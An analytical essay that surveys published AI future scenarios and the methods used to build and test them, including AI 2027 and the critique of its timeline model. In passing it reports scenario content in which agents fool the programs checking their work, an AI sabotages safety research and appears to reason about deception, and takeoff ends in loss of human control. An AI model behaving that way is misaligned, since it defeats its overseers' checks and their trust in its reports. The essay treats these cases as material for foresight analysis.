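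Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, use quantitative text analysis software to extract material for the archetypes from documents about the future. A person then writes up this material as full narratives. They tried the method on the future of work and report that it saves a lot of time without making the scenarios worse. Because the method is a variation on Dator's, it does not independently test whether his four types are the right ones. Kilian and colleagues' clustering of expert ratings also works from the bottom up, but it groups the elements of possible futures instead of finished scenarios.

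A different collection can produce a different number of types. *The six scenario archetypes framework* (Fergnani and Song, 2020) derived six from 140 science fiction films. The name of one, "Growth & Decay", joins two things Dator keeps apart. Films are an odd sample, since a future without problems makes a dull film. But Dator's material also reflected what people chose to write about, and there is no obvious reason for four to be the correct number.

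The popularity of an archetype does not show that it is likely, because scenario writers read each other's work. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges drawing on an earlier RAND study of emerging technology, Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways that climate researchers use. If five teams have read the same reports, a future that appears in all five teams' scenarios may have only one or two independent sources.

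### The types in published AI work

Several institutions have published sets of AI scenarios for policymakers. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present the Centre's five scenarios: "Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". They acknowledge that speed and concentration, the two drivers that mainly separate the scenarios, have no precise definition.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios of how AGI might alter the balance of power. RAND's summary, which geopolitic.ro (2025) reprinted, describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", AGI development is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts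 AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

The UK Government Office for Science has replaced the five scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* with an updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, meant as a shared baseline for the whole British government. In one of the updated scenarios, the economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs and developers neglect safety because they are racing each other.

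The table groups these scenarios, with some from earlier sections, into seven types. The grouping is an interpretation, and some entries, such as the risk that a country cheats on an agreement, are inferred from the type rather than taken from a particular story.

| Type | Pace of progress | Who controls the strongest systems | Agreement between states | Main danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
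| Stagnation | Levels off | Several developers, with cheap open models widely available | Limited and voluntary | Losses for those who bet on rapid progress | "Plateau" (first ending); Korinek's "business as usual" |
| Proliferation | Jumps, then spreads | Anyone who can download a model | Emergency laws after the damage | Mass misuse, especially hacking | "Plateau" (second ending) |
| Corporate concentration | Fast, but agents still need human oversight | A few American companies | Little; the US restricts chip exports | Companies that governments cannot challenge | "Big AI" |
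| Race | Fast | Rival states or companies | Weak | Neglected safety, possibly war | "Arms Race"; "Cold War 2" |
| Dominance by one country | Fast enough to reach AGI | One country, with others trailing | On the leader's terms | Power without a counterweight | "The New '90s" |
| Takeoff | Very fast, as AI improves AI | The first developer to automate research, then perhaps nobody | Too slow to keep up | Loss of human control | "Take-off"; *AI 2027* |
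| Agreed restraint | Deliberately held back | Developers under international limits | Binding | A participant secretly breaks the deal | "Diplomacy"; "The Corked Bottle"; *AI 2040* |

Races appear most often. The Centre and RAND each have one, as does GO-Science in the scenario just described, and *AI 2027* combines a race between the United States and China with a takeoff. Agreed restraint and stagnation also recur. Proliferation appears only as one ending of the Centre's slow scenario, and corporate concentration gets a full scenario only in "Big AI". Races may be more common than corporate concentration because the institutions write for governments. A foreign ministry official can easily see how a race with China affects her work, but she may see a software supplier's growing power as another department's problem.

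Most of these scenarios fall into three of Dator's four types. "Big AI" and the first ending of "Plateau" are forms of continued growth, although the Centre for Future Generations says no AI scenario is business as usual, because even existing systems can change work and culture. Takeoff is transformation. Collapse appears mainly in an extreme form, as the human extinction at the end of *AI 2027*'s race. No scenario in the table shows society declining for decades but surviving, or a war or pandemic unrelated to AI ending AI development. The Centre's method makes such futures hard to reach because it left a global recession and a Chinese move on Taiwan out of its drivers.

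Discipline, in Dator's full sense, is almost absent. People in the restraint scenarios hold AI back out of fear. The world in "The Corked Bottle" stops AI development after an accident, and the governments in *AI 2040* delay superintelligence so that it arrives safely. These scenarios are closer to Hines's new equilibrium. None of them shows people deciding to keep teaching, medicine or art in human hands even though the machines are safe and cheaper. This gap is significant because societies sometimes refuse useful technologies for moral or religious reasons. The Centre warns that many people underestimate how much society might resist AI, but it excluded public backlash from its drivers.

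### What makes an archetype usable

To help with planning, an archetype should differ from the others in how one event leads to another, not only in speed or mood. Observable conditions should define it, so that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it holds. It should call for different decisions from the others. And it should remain recognisable when a writer changes the names, dates and triggering events.

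Some published sets do not fully meet the requirement about structure. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes its four scenarios as ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. This scale suits the OECD's aim of giving analysts a baseline for studying impacts, but positions on a scale of speed are not archetypes in Dator's sense, any more than low, medium and high forecasts of oil demand are. Korinek's three scenarios have a similar problem, since two of them differ mainly in when human-level AI arrives. That difference may still matter a great deal, because a country can retrain far more of its workforce in twenty years than in five.

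"Big AI" presents a scenario of corporate concentration with a strong structure, since the pattern would be the same if events moved half as fast. A few American companies control chips, cloud computing, data and distribution. Those advantages bring in customers, and the billions needed to train the next model keep newcomers out. Investors and worried officials then push developers to stop publishing their strongest models, which removes the main alternative.

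It also calls for different decisions from the other types. A government that expects this future would look at competition law, at whether customers can move their data to another supplier, and perhaps at public computing facilities. A treaty on dangerous research would do little about it. Different events could also lead to the same type of future. In "Big AI", a series of crises over deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) pushes the United States towards restricting open models in 2027. A court ruling that made developers liable for misuse could have the same effect.

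Observability is harder, because the Centre's test for a clear front-runner, a lead of at least a year, doesn't quite fit. In "Big AI", a handful of companies hold the power, and they could be level with each other while everyone else depends on them. A better test would be the largest few companies' combined share of computing power or of business customers, with a threshold set in advance.

Stagnation counts as a separate type only if it is defined more carefully. If it just means slow progress, it is another point on the OECD's scale. "Plateau" offers a more useful version, in which larger training runs bring sharply diminishing returns and agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. This version makes a structural claim that money no longer buys much progress. If a government believed that, it could spend its budget on adopting existing tools instead of competing at the frontier.

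The definition also has to specify what stagnates. GO-Science notes that even if AI progress slowed significantly, developers could still gain capability by finding new ways to integrate AI and turn it into products. In the first ending of "Plateau", the biggest new model disappoints while assistants and research tools each attract tens of millions of users, so use grows even though the best model's abilities stagnate.

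Changing a detail also undermines "Plateau" more than "Big AI". Progress in "Plateau" slows because good data is scarce and investors have lost confidence. If lost confidence were the only cause, progress could resume as soon as investors returned, and a government that had dismantled its AI safety institute in the meantime would regret it. If the data shortage were the only cause, more money might not help for years. In the second ending, the final training run succeeds, so the future is no longer one of stagnation, even though it still appears under "Plateau".

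### When types mix

The greatest weakness of archetypes is that the world need not stay in one. Dator acknowledges that some images of the future fit into two or more of the piles he sorted them into. For example, in his disciplined future for space exploration, people live in small self-sufficient communities after a short dark age of economic, environmental and political collapse. Hines and colleagues also allow for mixed starting points, such as a system whose baseline is already a collapse.

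They also propose that the types tend to occur in a particular order. A system begins in the baseline, passes through either a collapse or a new equilibrium, and eventually reaches transformation. They compared this pattern with 78 historical scenario sets and with what later happened in each field, and found some support for it. Transformation followed a new equilibrium more often than a collapse. Systems rarely reached transformation quickly, and they argue that going directly from baseline to transformation is usually too large a jump.

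This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the takeoff archetype, in which AI goes from useful tool to superhuman researcher within a year or two. Hines and colleagues include the early signs of a change when they measure how long it took. Their history of Airbnb begins with couch-surfing in the late 1990s and runs through the company's founding in 2008 to its stock-market listing in 2020. Measured this way, a takeoff in 2028 would end a process that began in laboratories in the 1950s, so it would fit their pattern of slow change. Their literature review also found no clear rule for deciding when a transformation is complete, so researchers have to judge each case with hindsight.

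Classifying a future is also difficult because its type can depend on which system the observer has in mind. Hines and colleagues point out that the change in the Airbnb example was huge for the company but much smaller for the lodging business, whose major firms survived and work much as before. Similarly, the crash in the first ending of "Plateau" is a collapse for AI start-ups, a new equilibrium for the large developers that survive, and close to the baseline for a hospital that keeps using the same diagnostic software.

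*AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a mixed case. Until 2040 it describes agreed restraint, but the United States and China have to verify their deal because they are still rivals. The restraint has an end date, after which superintelligence arrives and the scenario becomes one of transformation. Its main argument is that ten years under one type of future can make the next one safer, and classifying the scenario under a single type would leave this out.

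The GO-Science scenario of racing developers, also from 2026, combines several types at once. A finance ministry would see the growth it hoped for, while an employment ministry would face mass job displacement and a security ministry would face a race. GO-Science rates the scenario on six measures, and it scores high on capability and displacement and low on security, cooperation and distribution. Ratings like these can describe a mixture without assigning it to one type, but they don't show why the scores occur together.

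GO-Science expects that the real future may contain elements of all its scenarios, so checking a policy against one type at a time may not be enough. A retraining programme might look affordable in a future of mass job displacement, and extra military spending might look affordable in an AI race. If both happened together, the programme and the military spending would compete for the same budget.

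## Writing the story and checking it before events

A combination of driver values describes a situation but not the events that led to it. For example, "automated research, a slim American lead and no treaty" could describe 2028 or 2035, and it doesn't specify who brought the situation about. To turn it into a narrative, a writer starts from the present, extends the trends she trusts, and works out at each step what the main actors want and can do. Where an actor could reasonably go either way, the story branches, and she can follow each choice to its own ending.

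*AI 2027* illustrates this process clearly. It starts from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 and mainly extends the trend in computing power. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. By late 2025 the fictional company OpenBrain has trained a model with 10²⁷, and its new data centres will allow it to train one with 10²⁸, about 500 times as many as GPT-4.

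OpenBrain wants to beat both China and its American competitors, so it uses this computing power to build AI that speeds up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithmic progress is 50% faster. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so this speedup would make overall progress about 25% faster.

The speedup gives China a motive to steal the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because its own research could then go nearly 50% faster. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and its best company is roughly six months behind. Its spies think they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They can take the current model, or wait for a better one and risk being shut out. A reader who expects them to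 choose differently can point to the exact place where she disagrees with the story.

At the branch point in autumn 2027, the evidence has to be strong enough to give the committee a reason to stop, but not so strong that only a reckless committee would carry on. Agent-3, an older OpenBrain system that tests its successor, Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to sabotage them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception a lot, but such probes are prone to false alarms. OpenBrain's Chinese competitor is two months behind.

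### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over. Writing in chronological order makes it harder to fit events to a conclusion chosen in advance, and a second draft lets writers fix early periods that caused problems later in the story.

For the slowdown ending, the team did choose the outcome in advance. It asked what would most likely lead from the same branch point to a future in which humans stay in control, and it went through several versions. The team does not recommend the course of action in this ending, and says it disagrees with many of the choices in both endings.

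The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Separate research supplements explain the story's forecasts, including when AI will automate coding, how quickly progress will accelerate after that, and what goals advanced systems might have.

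Late in the story, the writers have to guess the strategy of systems smarter than they are, and they compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They could have written that Agent-4 somehow finds a way to win, but they thought this would lose much of the project's value. A specific plan is probably wrong, but readers can look for the point at which someone could have stopped it.

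### Letting other people play the actors

A writer working alone decides what everyone wants, and may have the Chinese government do whatever the plot needs. In a tabletop exercise, someone else plays China and has no interest in serving the plot. The AI Futures Project found that its exercises forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI. The exercises also kept the leading American companies separate, whereas the written story combines them into one fictional company, OpenBrain, with competitors three to nine months behind. This makes the story easier to read but removes most of the rivalry between nearly equal companies.

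In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argues for role-play by comparing it with other ways of imagining the future. Novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, are rarely held responsible for misleading anyone, and tend to give AI a robot body because an algorithm is hard to put on screen. Experts who write alone produce better arguments, but their predictions still tend to be poor, partly because each expert works from one discipline and misses feedback from elsewhere. Surveys collect many opinions without the reasons behind them.

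Avin thinks participatory methods, including workshops and role-play, may be the most promising, as long as they are realistic, draw on several fields and use data. This conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI.

Role-play is good at producing moves that the organisers had not thought of, but much worse at showing how often those moves would happen. If 20 out of 25 games ended in an arms race, that might be because the players were competitive and had read the same articles about arms races, or because the rules rewarded speed. A player may also have ten minutes to make a decision, while a real president has months, help from advisers and an election to consider.

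### The Centre's drafts and numbers

The Centre for Future Generations also wrote forwards, one year at a time, and reused text where scenarios began the same way. The writers used the drivers as a checklist. If a scenario had no powerful open models, for example, they explained why instead of leaving the subject out. This is a simple way to avoid ignoring factors that would complicate a scenario.

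The 20-person expert group followed parts of the Delphi method, in which specialists comment in several rounds. The group received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in structured sessions that November. Some experts who had missed those sessions commented between January and April 2025. Everyone could comment on plausibility and gaps, while specialists got questions about their own fields, such as whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.

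The Centre's work is not an independent check on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were both in the Centre's expert group, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own. If the two projects agree about how fast AI could develop, that is partly because they consulted some of the same people.

The Centre also gave each scenario two sets of numbers. The first is the size of the largest training run, starting from an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI. At first, this size grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in "Plateau", 3 in "Big AI", 3.25 in "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race", and 3.5 in "Take-off". Growth then slows in every scenario, most sharply in "Plateau", as developers run into limits on electricity, chips and data.

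The other set tracks automated research through RE-Bench, a test of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 means the AI has not improved on the starting solution, and 1 means it has matched a strong reference solution. The score starts at 0.75 in 2024 and rises by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, with exceptions for major events. The median forecast for the end of 2025 on the prediction site Metaculus was 1.21, the same as the Centre's figure for "Take-off", its most extreme scenario.

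These numbers come from the narratives. The Centre first decided that progress was slow in "Plateau" and then chose growth rates to match, so the graph cannot be evidence for the story. The Centre presents the figures as illustrations and says that the differences between scenarios matter more than any single value. *AI 2027* makes a stronger claim, offering its supplements as reasons to believe its dates.

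### Five criteria

A reader can judge how well a scenario is built before any of its events are due. Abdelwahed and colleagues took the four conditions in their program Polyscene from the literature on scenario planning, which also includes a fifth criterion for the set of scenarios as a whole.

| Criterion | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It could happen | Ask why each actor would do this, and what the event leads to |
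| Internally consistent | Its parts do not contradict each other | Write down what can never be true together, and compare every stage with the list |
| Relevant | It bears on the user's decision | See whether something the user cares about changes |
| Challenging | It contests what the user expects | Write down the expected outcome first, then compare |
| Differentiated | The scenarios differ in structure | See whether one is just a faster, slower or milder version of another |

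Suppose a national institute of accountants has to decide whether to expand its training college, and a consultant gives it this invented scenario:

> In 2027 a company called Northlight releases an AI agent that can prepare a small firm's accounts. In 2028 parliament passes a law that a qualified person must check and sign every set of accounts. A competitor then publishes a similar agent that anyone can download. By 2029 the large accountancy firms file most accounts with no human involved, and by 2030 they have halved their intake of trainees.

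The story is inconsistent. If the 2028 law is still in force, the firms can't openly file accounts that nobody has signed. Cross-impact balances test whether a set of final conditions fits together, but this contradiction is in the middle of the story, so the consultant has to check each year of the story too. She could fix the contradiction by having the firms keep a few senior accountants who each sign hundreds of accounts a day.

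The competitor's decision to give away its AI agent isn't yet plausible. Abdelwahed and colleagues accept an action if it serves the actor's aims, responds to another actor's action, or prepares for a later action that does either. The competitor has no reason to give the agent away, and nothing happens as a result. The consultant could make the competitor a cloud computing company that profits when more people run agents, and could have small accountancy firms also stop hiring because they use the free agent.

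The scenario is relevant because the number of trainees matters to a training college. Polyscene checks relevance by comparing the end of a story with its beginning, so it can miss important damage in between. If recruitment collapsed in 2028 and recovered by 2030, the comparison would show no change, although the college might have gone bankrupt in the meantime. A human reader should look at the low point as well as the end.

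The scenario challenges the institute's plans if they assume steady recruitment. If the institute has already decided to close the college, it would learn more from a scenario in which recruitment grows.

To differentiate the set, the consultant needs a scenario with a different chain of causes. For example, the signing law could make qualified people scarce, so firms double their intake of trainees. A version in which recruitment halves in 2034 would be the original story with a delay.

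Language models could produce a draft like the consultant's in seconds, and researchers have tried using them to write foresight scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite studies in which the models' narratives read smoothly but were often inconsistent, and in which invented facts made them less credible. Fluent prose makes a contradiction like the one about the signing law easier to miss. Newer models may be better at keeping a long story consistent, but checking for contradictions takes little work in any case. The analyst can write her list of impossible combinations before she asks for a draft, then have a person or a separate program check each stage against it. Polyscene, by contrast, follows every rule the analyst gives it but produces a bare sequence of events. A language model could turn that sequence into prose, as long as someone checks that the model has not added any events.

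### One curve behind the dates

With those changes, the accountancy scenario could meet all five criteria. But the criteria don't test whether recruitment would fall by half or by a tenth, or whether the fall would happen by 2030. *AI 2027* has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its dates rely on a separate mathematical model. In 2025 a computational physicist examined the code for the part of that model that predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than human engineers.

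The simpler of the model's two methods uses METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability. The model started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a central estimate of 4.5 months for its doubling time. It then estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. One of the two main forecasters set this threshold at a month and a half of human work, while Lifland set it at ten years.

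In one version of the model, the horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months. In another, which each forecaster gave about a 40% chance, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) / *a* months.

As *n* grows, this total approaches T / *a*, which is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon on this curve becomes infinite in less than four years. The date would be the same even if the horizon started at a nanosecond. Before that date, the horizon would pass a threshold of a trillion years. The curve's shape also affects the earlier dates the forecasters cared about, though they did not intend the curve to run that far. The table applies the formula to their two thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours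 in a year.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 80. With steady doubling, the higher threshold is reached 28 months after the lower one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap shrinks to eight months, and at 20% to about two. The more the curve accelerates, the less it matters how good an AI has to be to count as a superhuman coder. The original model nevertheless fixed the figure at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty. When a reader changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

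The forecasters expected acceleration partly because horizons had grown faster in 2024 and 2025 than before. They also thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The physicist replied that long projects might be especially hard for AI because there are fewer examples to learn from. He also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, which had only 11 points, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

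The model also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research, so even the steady version accelerated. Applied to earlier years, this assumption implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made it only 3% to 30% faster.

The team preferred a more complicated method, which estimates when AI will reach a high score on RE-Bench and then adds time for the gaps between that test and real work. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters entered themselves. In Lifland's version, removing the research speedup delayed the median date by four years.

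Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked the physicist, paid him a $500 bounty and agreed to correct several mistakes and unclear passages, but they did not accept his main conclusion. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, considered their forecast the best available, and challenged critics to produce a better one. They first wrote in their reply that the criticism would not move their overall median much, but later edited it to acknowledge that the resulting changes might move it significantly.

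Lifland was already working on a revised version when the audit appeared. It treated the 10% as uncertain and allowed the acceleration to begin later, and the median in his preferred method moved about two years later, to 2030. In December 2025 the team published a new model, which estimates when AI will automate coding and how fast progress will be afterwards. Its results still depend heavily on whether successive doublings get easier. When one user removed the assumption that they do, the model forecast an automated coder only in 2042.

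The team has a point that governments and companies need some estimate, and that assumptions are easier to see in a rough model than in a hunch. But the audit shows that a coherent story is weak evidence for its dates. China's reasons for stealing the weights and the committee's dilemma would be much the same if the superhuman coder arrived in 2032, so finding those scenes convincing gives a reader no evidence about whether each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Scenario writers could make this clear by printing the date of the key event under several assumptions next to the story, as in the table above.

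### Smooth stories and hidden guesses

A sympathetic critic of *AI 2027*, who expected events to go only slightly slower, still found its course unrealistically smooth. Choosing the most plausible next step each time naturally produces such a course. Suppose each quarter has a 15% chance of a major disruption, such as a war, a financial crash or a strict new law. In any given quarter, the most likely outcome is no disruption, so the writer never includes one. But the chance of ten quarters in a row without one, roughly the period from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

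Disruptions can also delay AI more than they can speed it up. A breakthrough in chip design might bring advances forward by a year, while a war over Taiwan or a strict international ban could delay them by many. A scenario without disruptions will therefore tend to place advances too early.

To address this problem, the writer can list the kinds of disruption that have hit other industries, draw a few at random, and rewrite the story from the point where each one occurs. She can then base her range of dates on all the versions. Adding only one disruption is not enough, because any particular war or crash is unlikely. The Centre for Future Generations does some of this by hand. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident slows the growth of training runs, and in "Hot War", an ending of "Arms Race", an invasion of Taiwan does the same.

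Stories also make guesses look like findings. In *AI 2027*, by late 2026 the world's AI systems need 38 gigawatts of power, the stock market has risen 30% in a year, and 10,000 people attend a protest against AI in Washington. The trends behind this part of the story could support an estimate of power use, but hardly an estimate of a protest's size, and *AI 2027* states both with the same confidence. It warns in boxes beside the text that the uncertainty grows after 2026 and again in autumn 2027. These warnings help readers compare how uncertain different years are, but don't show which statements within a year are guesses.

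The remedy is to label individual steps. A writer could mark the power figure as an extrapolation, China's share of computing power as an estimate, and the protest as an invention that makes the story concrete. She should also distinguish chance events that nobody can predict, such as a divided committee's vote, from unknowns that researchers can investigate, such as how easily AI systems persuade people. Readers who disagree about the scenario can then set aside a dispute over the invented protest and look for an experiment that would settle one about persuasion.

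## What scenarios are used for, and whether they help

A scenario with unreliable dates can still be useful. A planner can learn a lot about how her plan would fare from a story in which AI takes over most office work in 2028, even if the change comes in 2035. People use AI scenarios to test plans against several futures, find weak steps in policy proposals, choose which questions to forecast, rehearse decisions and inform the public. There is less evidence that scenarios improve any of these than their popularity suggests.

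### Testing a plan across several futures

Unum Limited, a British insurer, used scenarios to test its strategy in early 2025. It sells employers income protection, life insurance and other staff benefits, so its business depends heavily on how many people have jobs. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe the exercise in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. The strategy team began with the "ghost scenario", the future that the existing strategy takes for granted. Unum's executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI disrupting employment only moderately.

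At a workshop that February, the team handed out cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale. Each group worked out how events could plausibly lead to a particular set of outcomes by 2040. The team merged similar stories and kept three alternatives to the ghost scenario. The scenarios tested assumptions about whether AI would mainly replace workers or create skilled jobs, and about how much the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. In March, the executives looked for the risks and opportunities that their 2030 strategy would face in each scenario.

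An insurer in this position might find that a plan to sell more cover to large employers works in the ghost scenario but fails if those employers cut their office staff by half. It could then develop products for self-employed people, or wait to expand until it sees how hiring changes. Ramirez and colleagues report that the exercise clarified how the main uncertainties could affect Unum's choices, but they don't name a choice that changed. One of them was a senior manager at Unum, so this is the company's own view of its exercise.

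Governments can test laws in the same way. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their five drivers, which include the speed of development and the number of leading developers, give 486 combinations, too many to assess by hand, so they mostly looked at one driver at a time. This can miss problems that appear only when drivers combine. For example, regulators might cope with a few dominant firms if progress were slow, or with rapid progress if many firms competed. But if a few firms progressed rapidly, one of them could control the market before a court finished hearing the first case.

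### Searching simulated futures for failures

Robust decision making can handle far more combinations because it uses a computer model instead of written stories. The analyst runs a plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and marks the runs in which the plan fails. She looks for a simple description of those runs, changes the plan to address them, and tests it again. The goal is a plan that performs acceptably in most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

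Finding the simple description is called scenario discovery, a method that Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in 2010. The usual algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one end of an input's range, so that failures make up more and more of what remains. It ends with a "box", which is a set of limits on a few inputs. Two measures show how good the box is:

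- **Coverage** is the share of all the failures that fall inside the box.
- **Density** is the share of the runs inside the box that are failures.

Suppose a government wants to set up a fund to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. Its analyst simulates 1,000 futures, and the fund runs out of money in 100 of them.

| Limits of the box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
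| More than 4% of jobs disappear each year | 250 | 90 | 90% | 36% |
| The same, and courses last over 18 months | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| The same, and tax revenue falls | 45 | 42 | 42% | 93% |

Each added limit raises the density but lowers the coverage. The middle box is probably the most useful, because it contains most of the failures and a minister can remember that the fund fails when jobs disappear quickly and courses are long. It also suggests a remedy, since the government can shorten the courses.

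EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software guide, gives a real example modelled on Bryant and Lempert's work. Of its 882 runs, 89 are of interest. The algorithm finds a box with 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51% (45/89). But the box has limits on six inputs, which makes it hard to explain, and some of those limits may reflect chance patterns in the runs. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns that the algorithm tends to overfit in this way, and recommends a significance test for each limit.

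The retraining fund fails in 10% of the simulation's runs, but this doesn't mean it has a 10% chance of failing in the real world. Analysts commonly sample evenly across the range they have chosen for each input, so the fund would have failed in more of the runs if this analyst had allowed for faster job losses.

According to the website Uncertain Futures, planners used a scenario found in this way to compare strategies for the Central Valley in the 2013 California Water Plan. Water planners can build their models on long records of rainfall and demand, but there is much less data for modeling AI progress. Running more simulations also cannot correct an assumption that every run shares. For example, if every simulated future used the accelerating curve from *AI 2027*'s timeline model, the search could not reveal that a plan depended on that curve.

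### Finding the weak step in a proposal

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using scenarios to find flaws in policies that sound sensible. The person proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which adopting it makes the world better. At each step, she asks what happens next and whether every actor is doing what best serves its own interests, given what the others are doing. If she can't write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

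The project team found a gap in its own plans while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. Each country could gain a lead by secretly continuing, and each knows the other is tempted to do the same, so neither can safely stop unless it can check on the other. The team realised that much of the verification technology needed for a robust agreement did not exist yet, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

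This changed the team's advice as well as its plot. Someone arguing for a pause in general terms can assume that inspectors will be able to do their job, but having to date each event shows that governments must pay for the inspectors' tools years before they sign any agreement.

Other proposals fail because they have no next step. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI. Suppose the United States wins by a year. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, sell China access, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These choices would lead to very different worlds, and "win the race" doesn't specify which choice the government intends to make.

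The project also applies the test to liability law, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. It returns to the autumn of 2027 in *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability may have prevented some risky public releases by then. But it does little about OpenBrain's unreleased system or the fear of losing to China, so the project concludes that liability does not address the main problem.

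That conclusion depends on the scenario. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Big AI", a few companies sell AI agents to millions of customers and the courts work normally, so the threat of lawsuits could change what the companies release. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might help in other futures or as part of a larger package, and that passing the test does not make a policy good. It compares this to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand from every bidder but which isn't enough to win the contract.

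One reader objected that national leaders often act on pride or impulse, so a story in which everyone pursues their interests could mislead. The project's writers can include actors who fail to follow their interests, but are expected to explain why. This rule is sensible because it stops writers from making a president irrational just to make the plot work.

### Finding the questions worth forecasting

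Scenarios can also show which uncertainties matter to a decision. Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three scenarios for the arrival of AGI with three from the AI company Anthropic for how hard it will be to make AI safe, giving a grid of nine futures.

A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to consider how hard AI safety is, as well as when AGI might arrive. Considered alone, 20 years until AGI may seem better than five, but if safety turns out to be easy, a delay might mainly postpone the benefits, and the government might prefer the earlier date. The government should therefore also ask forecasters about safety, for example, whether a particular safety method will still work on the largest models of 2028.

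The grid can also show that a forecast is unnecessary. If protecting AI models from theft is worthwhile in all nine futures, the government can start now without waiting for agreement on dates.

People can identify the right question and still forecast the answer badly. Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no predictions about AI on Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The Metaculus forecasters did better than that, but not by enough for a government to rely on a single forecast.

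### Rehearsing decisions

In a rehearsal, people play through a decision they might later have to make. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* helped its writers, but officials could use the same format to prepare.

For example, a ministry could recreate the committee's decision about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. One group of officials would get the committee's evidence and decide whether to shut the system down, while other players act as the company's engineers, the Chinese government and the press. The group might discover that nobody in the ministry has the authority to order a shutdown, or that the ministry has never discussed how much evidence would justify one. The ministry could fix either problem years before a real case, and the fix would be useful even if the scenario's date is wrong.

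Rehearsals can also teach bad habits. If the suspicious system turns out to be dangerous in every exercise, players will learn to shut systems down on weak evidence. The organisers should sometimes make the system harmless and show players the harm an unnecessary shutdown causes.

### The Shell case

The usual evidence that this kind of preparation works is the story of Shell and the 1973 oil crisis. In the early 1970s, most of the oil industry expected demand for cheap oil to keep growing. In 1972, Pierre Wack's planning team at Shell compared this expectation with scenarios in which the producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Wack later argued that the industry's expectation would come true only if several miracles happened at once, such as producers being content to pump as much oil as consumers wanted. After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers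 cut output and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

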